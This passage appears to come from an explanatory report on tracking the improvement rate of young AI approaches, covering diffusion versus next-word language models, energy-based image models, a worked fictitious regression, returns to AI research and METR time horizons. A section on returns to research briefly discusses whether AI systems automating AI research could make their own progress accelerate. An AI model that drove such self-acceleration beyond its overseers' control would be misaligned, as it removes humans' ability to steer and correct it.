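Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps when text is scarce in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, one using diffusion and the other next-word prediction. Each model saw 96 billion tokens, including repeats, but the number of unique tokens varied between pairs. Next-word prediction did better when all 96 billion tokens were unique. With 0.5 billion unique tokens repeated 192 times, diffusion overtook it and did about as well as next-word prediction trained on three times as much unique text.

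The more unique text the models had, the later diffusion models overtook next-word predictors. With more than 1.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion did not overtake within the 96 billion tokens of training. It overtook sooner when the models were larger, because next-word predictors with up to 8 billion parameters learned what they could from a small collection of text and then began to overfit. Training on better text delayed the crossover slightly.

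Ni and colleagues then trained a diffusion model and a next-word prediction model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion unique tokens, nearly all Python code. The diffusion model overtook the other on all the coding tests they report and was still improving when training stopped. In the earlier experiments, diffusion had not overtaken next-word prediction after ten passes over the same amount of web text, and someone who stopped there would have concluded that diffusion was worse.

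Random hiding acts as noise, which is known to reduce overfitting, but this does not seem to fully explain diffusion's advantage. When the researchers hid 10% of the input tokens from the next-word predictor too, it improved but did not catch up, and hiding many more made it much worse. Dropout also helped without closing the gap.

Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion needs more than 100 times as much training computation as next-word prediction to reach its best performance, although that best is usually higher. The extra computation could be worthwhile for clinical records or robot logs, where only half a billion tokens may be available. It looks much less worthwhile for ordinary web text, unless the supply of new text stops growing while computation becomes cheaper.

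### The best point or the last point

The result with scarce text also depends on when one measures. Next-word predictors learn quickly and then overfit, so a comparison after a fixed number of passes may measure them long after they performed best. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained both kinds of model on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. After 50 passes, diffusion had the lower loss at all but the smallest sizes. But when they stopped each model at its best point, next-word prediction had the lower loss at every size. Its best result was 6.58 bits per token after 18 passes, compared with 7.08 for diffusion after 31.

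This does not overturn the larger study. The Shakespeare collection is about 33,000 times smaller than the Python one, and the loss reported for diffusion is an upper limit, so its true loss may be lower. Ni and colleagues also found that the loss can rise while scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning keep improving. An overfitted model becomes too confident about some tokens, which increases its loss, but it may still rank the right answer above the wrong ones. Stopping training at the lowest loss can therefore prevent further gains in test scores.

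A fair comparison would choose each model's stopping point separately, by its performance on the task that matters. Fraij and Dauncey do this for loss. For coding, that would mean comparing each model's best test score over the whole run.

### Slopes when text is plentiful

Most developers of general language models have so far needed to use computation efficiently more than they have needed to reuse text, and the early evidence on efficiency was against diffusion. A separate study led by Shen Nie, which shares three authors with Ni's, found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much computation as next-word prediction to reach the same loss. The exponents were almost the same, 0.0615 for diffusion and 0.0633 for next-word prediction, so diffusion was behind and was not catching up.

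von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, thought this result might reflect poor settings, since Nie's group had used one learning rate and one batch size throughout. They adjusted both in 510 training runs, with models of 25 million to 570 million parameters. They then used the fitted lines to predict the loss of much larger models and trained those to check, up to a uniform diffusion model with 10 billion parameters and 10^22 operations. The losses closely matched the predictions, even with 50 times as much computation as any run in the fit.

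This is good evidence that a young design's slope can forecast its own progress, but much weaker evidence that the design will overtake anything. Von Rütte and colleagues trained no next-word predictors. Their largest model matches the trend of DeepSeek's language models, but they warn that the two losses are not directly comparable, in part because theirs mixes passages whose beginning the model was given with passages it had to predict from scratch. The text and the tokens also differ, which alone can change an exponent.

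The study trained both methods on the same text and tuned them with the same care, so their slopes can be compared. The exponent was 0.0522 for uniform diffusion and 0.0496 for masked diffusion. Uniform diffusion's loss was 3.2% higher than masked diffusion's at 10^18 operations but only 1.7% higher at 10^21. If the gap keeps shrinking by half a percentage point for each tenfold increase in operations, it will close at somewhat more than 10^24. For years researchers favored masked diffusion because it did better in small tests, so its better results at that scale may have hidden its slower rate of improvement.

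The study also suggests that diffusion could reduce the amount of text needed even when none is repeated. If computation grew a millionfold, the best amount of text would grow about 290-fold for uniform diffusion, compared with 700-fold to 1,600-fold for next-word prediction in three published estimates. But the exponents from Nie's study imply less than 140-fold for next-word prediction, so it is uncertain which method's need for text grows faster.

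| Comparison | Training text | Measure | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Plentiful | Computation for equal loss | Next-word prediction, 16-fold |
| Ni and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 96 billion tokens, one pass | General tests | Next-word prediction |
| Ni and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 0.5 billion tokens, 192 passes | General tests | Diffusion |
| Ni and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens, about 150 passes | Coding tests | Diffusion |
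| Fraij and Dauncey | 302,000 tokens, best stopping point | Loss | Next-word prediction |
| Fraij and Dauncey | 302,000 tokens, 50 passes | Loss | Diffusion, at most sizes |

A model's speed matters as well as the number of operations it uses. Ni and colleagues calculate that a diffusion model taking one step per token uses 16 times as many operations as next-word prediction to write 16 tokens, and about 4,700 times as many to write 4,096. A next-word model can store and reuse its earlier work, while a diffusion model of this kind recalculates the whole passage at every step. But diffusion models can do much of that work in parallel and fill in several tokens per step, so a user may get an answer sooner. Several companies already sell or demonstrate diffusion models mainly on their speed.

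### An early lead on one coding test

The two Python models provide a rare record of the same challenger's progress on several programming tests. On MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, diffusion overtook next-word prediction early in training. On HumanEval, another such collection, it did so only near the end. Anyone following only HumanEval would have missed the correct early sign on MBPP.

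Both collections ask for short Python functions, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how they ran the tests rather than from diffusion learning one kind of programming before another. Each MBPP question came with three solved examples, whereas the HumanEval questions came with none. Diffusion may have been able to write the programs for some time before it could do so without being shown the format. Running both tests with and without examples would easily settle this.

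Two curves that are close together can also cross early or late by chance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A lead is more credible if it persists over many checkpoints and appears on a second test of the same skill.

The size of a lead can also mislead. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model for 480 passes over 1 billion tokens and compared it with a next-word prediction model. The diffusion model scored 56% against 41% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible ending to a short description, and 33% against 29% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Its lead was 15 points on HellaSwag and 4 on MMLU. But both tests offer four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the diffusion model scored about twice as far above chance as the next-word model on both.

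### When a lead does not carry over

A model's loss can fall as predicted while it still fails completely at some tasks. The 10-billion-parameter diffusion model closely matched its predicted loss, yet it solved none of the HumanEval coding problems and only 2.4% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K. von Rütte and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which came from general web pages with no dedicated mathematics or code. The success of the model trained on Python, by contrast, is limited to code. It shows that diffusion can make good use of scarce code, but not that diffusion would write better essays than a standard transformer, or even better code if the transformer had trillions of fresh tokens to train on.

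Energy-based transformers show that a promising trend on one sub-task may not appear on others. Gladstone and colleagues found that the gain from choosing among several candidates grew during training, from 4–8% to 10–14%, and they projected this growth to the scale of a modern language model. Only one of their benchmarks showed the trend: Dyck Languages, in which the model has to close brackets in the right order. They suggest that perplexity may be an imperfect measure of it. Bracket matching is a poor basis for projecting overall performance because it has a definite right answer that a model can check against the earlier text, which is unusual in ordinary writing.

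The clearest failure was in generating images from captions. The energy-based models that Gladstone and colleagues tried produced blurred images, even though one trained to remove noise from pictures did better than a diffusion transformer with 1% as many passes through the network. The denoising result looks like an excellent early sign for image generation, because diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step.

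Noise removal had left out the hard part of the job. A noisy picture of a giraffe has roughly one correct clean version, while the caption "a giraffe" fits many pictures. The training method shapes the energy into a single valley around the right answer. If there are many right answers, their valleys merge into one, and the lowest point is an average of them. Progress on lightly noisy pictures would not have revealed this, because the difficulty hardly arises there. An investor choosing a sub-task to follow should therefore check that it includes what makes the whole job hard.

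The failure came more from that training method than from energy-based models in general. Two of the original researchers later worked on a different method, which lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) used it to train a 609-million-parameter model that generated sharp images. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Their model improved more steeply with training computation than three diffusion-type models of similar size, and overtook them at the highest computing budget.

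The comparison leaves out guidance, a standard technique that pushes a diffusion model's output closer to the requested category. Without guidance, the best of the three rivals has an FID of 5.9 and the energy-based model 3.82. With guidance, the same rival reaches 1.42. Someone comparing the models on picture quality would use guidance, and on that measure the energy-based model is still behind.

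## How to track the improvement rate of a young AI approach

A young approach rarely has a ready-made record of its progress, so a funder who wants to know its improvement rate has to compile one. The funder should make several decisions before looking at any results, because each can change the measured rate by more than the difference between two approaches.

### Setting up the record

The record needs a written rule for which models belong to the approach. AI designs borrow from one another, and someone who decides case by case will tend to include the hybrids that did well. For diffusion language models, the rule might be that a model must be able to fill in hidden tokens in any order. The rule should also address models that start from an incumbent's trained parameters. Dream 7B, a diffusion model released in 2025, started from the parameters of Qwen2.5, a next-word predictor, and therefore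 owes much of its quality to the incumbent's training.

The metric should have no ceiling nearby, which rules out most test scores. The computation a model needs to reach a fixed loss or score is a better choice, since it can keep falling for a long time. Tracking it at two or more fixed levels is useful because the rate of improvement can differ with scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of training language models improved 1.5-fold a year in small runs but 2.5-fold in the largest ones. Comparing a small run in the first year with a large one in the last would give a rate that applies to neither scale.

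For each date, the record should show the best result anyone in the field has achieved and how many attempts people made. Suppose runs of the same design vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 10%. The best of ten runs will then be about 17% better than a typical one, and the best of a thousand about 38% better. If a field grows from ten runs a year to a thousand, its best result will therefore improve even if nobody has a new idea.

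Data on effort is harder to find. Published training runs are only a small part of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The record should therefore have separate columns for researcher-years, computation (including failed runs) and money. To combine people and computation, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. For example, suppose a team spends a third of its money on people and the rest on computation. If the number of people grows by 0.2 a year and computation grows by 0.5, the team's effort grows by 0.4.

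It is often unclear whose effort to count. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that in a new field a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one, because it starts so low. Suppose five people worked on an approach five years ago and 40 do now, while the wider field that supplies many of its ideas grew from 500 people to 1,000. The narrow count has doubled three times and the broad one once, so the same progress implies returns three times as high on the broad count. The best precaution is to calculate returns using each count and draw the boundary the same way for the incumbent.

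### Fitting six yearly results

The numbers in this example are made up. Efficiency is the compute the challenger's 2021 version needed to reach a fixed loss, divided by the compute the current version needs.

| Year | Efficiency | Natural logarithm | Cumulative researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 10 |
| 2022 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 16 |
| 2023 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 30 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 48 |
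| 2025 | 5.5 | 1.70 | 90 |
| 2026 | 6.0 | 1.79 | 130 |

The yearly rate is the slope of the best straight line through the logarithms:

k = Σ(t − t̄)·ln q / Σ(t − t̄)² = 6.71 / 17.5 = 0.38

where t is the year, t̄ is the average year and q is efficiency. This is a gain of about 47% a year. The scatter of the points around the line has a standard deviation of 0.156, so the standard error of the slope is 0.156/√17.5, or 0.037.

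Suppose the incumbent improves at 0.30 a year, and its record is long enough to make this figure almost exact. The challenger's estimated rate is then 0.08 higher. With only six data points for the challenger, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, so the true difference could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.19, and the challenger may be improving more slowly than the incumbent.

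The next step is to adjust for the growth of effort. The challenger's cumulative effort grew by 0.53 a year, and suppose the incumbent's grew by 0.40. Fitting the logarithm of efficiency against the logarithm of effort gives the challenger a β of 0.73, with a standard error of 0.05. The incumbent's β is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the challenger's effort had grown only as fast as the incumbent's, it would have improved at about 0.73 × 0.40 = 0.29 a year, compared with the incumbent's 0.30. The two β values differ by less than the standard error, so we can't tell from these data which approach has the higher returns to effort.

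Even these standard errors are probably too small. They assume that each year's deviation from the trend is independent of the others, as it would be if measurement error were the only cause. But in most technologies a good or bad year has a lasting effect. In that case, the best estimate is the average of the five yearly changes, 0.36, with a standard error of 0.12 and a range from 0.02 to 0.70.

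If the scatter stayed the same, a funder would have to wait for about seven yearly results to confirm a lead of 0.08 under the first assumption, and for more than 45 under the second. Measuring every month would not help much in the second case, because the uncertainty depends on how many years the record covers.

The six points also cannot show whether effort or the passage of time produced the gains, since both rise together. *Estimating Idea Production* gives a rule of thumb: if two causes have a correlation of ρ, n data points can distinguish them only as well as n(1 − ρ²) independent points would. It reports a correlation of 0.974 between American productivity and the number of researchers, which reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three. In the example, the logarithm of effort and the date have a correlation of 0.998. A year in which a funder suddenly doubled or withdrew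 the budget would be more informative than several ordinary years.

### Removing borrowed gains

Some of a challenger's progress comes from work on other things. In the example, if the challenger copied one component from the incumbent and this cut its computation by a third, that would account for a 1.5-fold gain. Over five years, that is 0.08 a year, which is the challenger's entire apparent lead.

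The effect of faster chips is the easiest to remove. Counting arithmetic operations instead of dollars or hours excludes most of it, but can also hide a real weakness. Chip makers design for the operations that established approaches use most, so a new approach may need few operations and still run slowly.

To exclude gains from components taken from the incumbent, a laboratory can rebuild the challenger's latest version without those components and measure it again. It should remove them all together, because Gundlach and colleagues found that components save less in combination than their separate savings suggest. Dividing the challenger's total gain by the separate gains of its borrowed components could therefore greatly understate its own improvement.

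A second test is to add the borrowed components to the challenger's oldest competent version. If the two tests give very different results, the borrowed and original parts depend on each other, and no single figure for the borrowed share is correct. Retraining old and new versions side by side also lets the laboratory repeat each run several times on the same data and chips, which greatly reduces measurement error.

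A system is sometimes counted as progress for an AI approach that contributes nothing to its results. Rezaee describes a test in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three widely cited forecasting models. The remaining models were far smaller and performed as well or better. Rezaee recommends asking where a system does the computation that solves the task, because a model may write code or call a specialized tool to do it.

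A challenger trained on a stronger incumbent's outputs gets some of the benefit of the incumbent's training, and this effect is hard to remove from its improvement rate. The cleanest check is to train two copies with the same amount of computation, one on the incumbent's outputs and one on human-written text, and to measure the improvement rate only on the second. If that is too expensive, the shape of the progress curve is weaker evidence. Progress that is fast at first and slows as the challenger nears the incumbent's level suggests copying, though it could slow there for other reasons.

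Gains that a young approach borrows from elsewhere are still useful to whoever buys the product. But copying something the incumbent already has can close a gap only once, and a new advance that both can use doesn't change which one is ahead.

### Measured returns to AI research

Several researchers have estimated the returns to research effort in AI, mainly to learn whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own progress. In the simplest models, they could if the returns exceed 1. The estimates also give an idea of how accurately anyone can measure the returns for a challenger.

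*Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, starts from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−φ)·I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. (The paper writes β for φ.) The returns to effort are r = λ/φ. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates, which is the same as β in k = β·g. Fitting the equation takes at least four measurements of A, and one more if the results contain random error.

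Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024 into the computing power needed for equal play, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 2.4. The full equation gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

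The simple ratio is much higher because it attributes all the progress to growth in effort. Stockfish would also have improved if its developers had run the same number of tests every year. The estimated λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests made progress only 31% faster. Fitting against cumulative effort, as in the fictitious example, accounts for steady work but treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. That assumption may be badly wrong for a challenger whose funding suddenly jumps.

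They had only an average rate of progress for the other fields, so they combined it with broad prior assumptions. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Field | Measure of effort | Returns | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | About 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
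| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimization | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Language models | Papers | About 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |

The chess interval is calculated from its standard error. Most of the other intervals are so wide that no one could detect a twofold difference in returns between two fields. The estimates also depend on which papers are counted. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use ideas from computer vision, so counting only language papers leaves out relevant research.

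Another estimate measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and computation from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 a year and computation by 1.3. With about two-thirds of the weight on computation, effort grew by 1.15 a year, while algorithms improved by 1.1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives returns of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers for the same technology.

The figure of 0.96 assumes that computation grows along with staff. If a funder pays only for more researchers, the returns fall to a third in Ho and Whitfill's simplest model. They could fall further, because nobody knows how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Researchers and computation could easily replace each other in their main model, but hardly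 could when they allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 in their 2026 calculation because they assume that algorithms and research effort both grew threefold a year. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improved tenfold a year, which would give 2.1. They found no data on how much computation companies use to run AI systems that help with research. Tadepalli, whose estimate is 1.07, calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24%.

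Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such numbers make a self-sustaining acceleration plausible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the work by Erdil and his colleagues as the most detailed available but finds the evidence inconclusive.

When two approaches are compared, using the same method for both estimates matters more than the absolute values, because some of the errors then cancel. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now add more than further analysis of old data. An experiment could, for example, randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper step: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both. A funder could put those questions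 to the leaders of a challenger's laboratory in an afternoon, but the leaders would have an obvious reason to be optimistic.

### METR's comparison of different kinds of task

The evaluation organization METR compares rates of progress on very different tasks by measuring an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, judged by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's original study of software and research tasks, the time horizon of AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

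METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends this to other kinds of work using nine existing benchmarks. METR assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, along a fixed type of curve. On its own tasks, each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that rate, a system with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. When only a benchmark's overall score is available, METR looks for the horizon that would produce that score, given the task lengths.

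| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months | 1.4–4.2 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months | 0.4 |

Computer use shows why level and rate need separate columns. A computer-use system whose horizon is 50 times shorter than that of a system that can write software is 5.6 doublings behind, or less than two years at four months per doubling. METR notes a possible cause that developers might fix: on one of the two benchmarks, the creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, so its position relative to the other tasks was getting worse.

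METR compared the same general line of AI systems on different tasks, whereas a funder would compare two approaches on the same tasks. The method carries over well because people would need to time each task only once to give the challenger and incumbent horizons in the same unit on every sub-task, even if one handles ten-second tasks and the other ten-hour tasks.

Time horizons are useful only where longer tasks are harder. On questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be a poor measure of its ability. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison. Before using time horizons for a challenger, a funder should check that longer tasks are harder for it too, since its difficulties may be different.

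METR warns that people may create benchmarks mainly for tasks on which they expect progress soon, which would make sub-tasks with slow progress rare in its data. It also had few tasks with short horizons, where most challengers start, and could not tell whether these tasks usually catch up or stagnate. Even so, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends in other domains as similar, though their absolute levels differ.

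A large benchmark can also have very few tasks near the level of the leading systems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading systems in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks were of that length. If a system solves half of them, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points. A horizon estimated from those 14 tasks alone would be uncertain by nearly a factor of two in either direction. A developer who trained specifically for a few of them could change the measured trend.

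### Selective reporting

People who develop a challenger usually choose which results to publish, and this can make its rate look too high even if they are honest. Suppose a challenger is really improving at 0.30 a year, the same as the incumbent, on each of ten sub-tasks. If each measured rate has a standard error of 0.12, the highest of the ten will be 0.48 on average. A paper that reports only that sub-task will make the challenger appear to be improving faster than the incumbent.

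Small choices in running a test can matter just as much. Rezaee cites an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues asked a language model questions about networks and changed only the wording used to describe each network. Accuracy moved by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Someone who tries several descriptions and publishes only the best result can report what looks like a year's progress without changing the model.

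Publishing the plan in advance would remove much of this freedom. The plan should name the tasks, the metric, the model sizes, the incumbent's version and tuning budget, and the rule for stopping a run. The advocates should file it with someone else, such as a funder or journal, because otherwise nobody will notice if a disappointing result never appears. A fixed plan is less flexible, and researchers in a young field may discover halfway through that they chose a poor metric. They can then add a better one, but should keep reporting the old one.

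Independent runs address a different problem, the bias that comes from developers' skill with their own design and their hopes for it. An outside group may have the opposite bias, since it will probably know the incumbent better and may test the challenger with unsuitable settings. The fairest arrangement is for the advocates to supply the settings and for outsiders to run both designs on data that neither side has used. Fresh data also protect against memorization. Rezaee reports that, for some impressive results on tabular data, Bordt and colleagues could not rule out that the model had already seen the benchmark.

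### Findings that should change a funder's confidence

A high yearly improvement rate from a handful of results should change a funder's mind only a little. Suppose one challenger in ten really has higher returns than its incumbent, and those challengers are twice as likely as the rest to show a lead like the one in the fictitious example. Seeing that lead raises the chance that a challenger has higher returns from 10% to about 18%.

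A successful forecast should count heavily. If the developers publish a predicted loss for a model ten times larger than any they have trained, and an outside group then trains it and gets that loss, luck and selective reporting are unlikely explanations. The test needs to include the incumbent too, because a challenger can follow its own trend perfectly and still fall further behind. Confidence should also rise if the gain remains after the developers remove borrowed components, or if progress continues through a year in which effort hardly grew.

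Some findings should lower confidence even while the headline numbers improve. The measured rate of improvement may halve when the first data point is left out. The number of researchers may grow without the pace of improvement increasing, which suggests that returns are falling or that the extra people are duplicating each other's work. Researchers may also switch benchmarks just as progress on the old one slows, which is a warning unless the old one had reached its ceiling.

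Missing results are harder to interpret than published ones. If a well-funded group publishes small models for three years and never a larger one, it may have tried and failed, or it may be keeping a success secret. A funder can ask to see the unpublished runs before paying for the next one.
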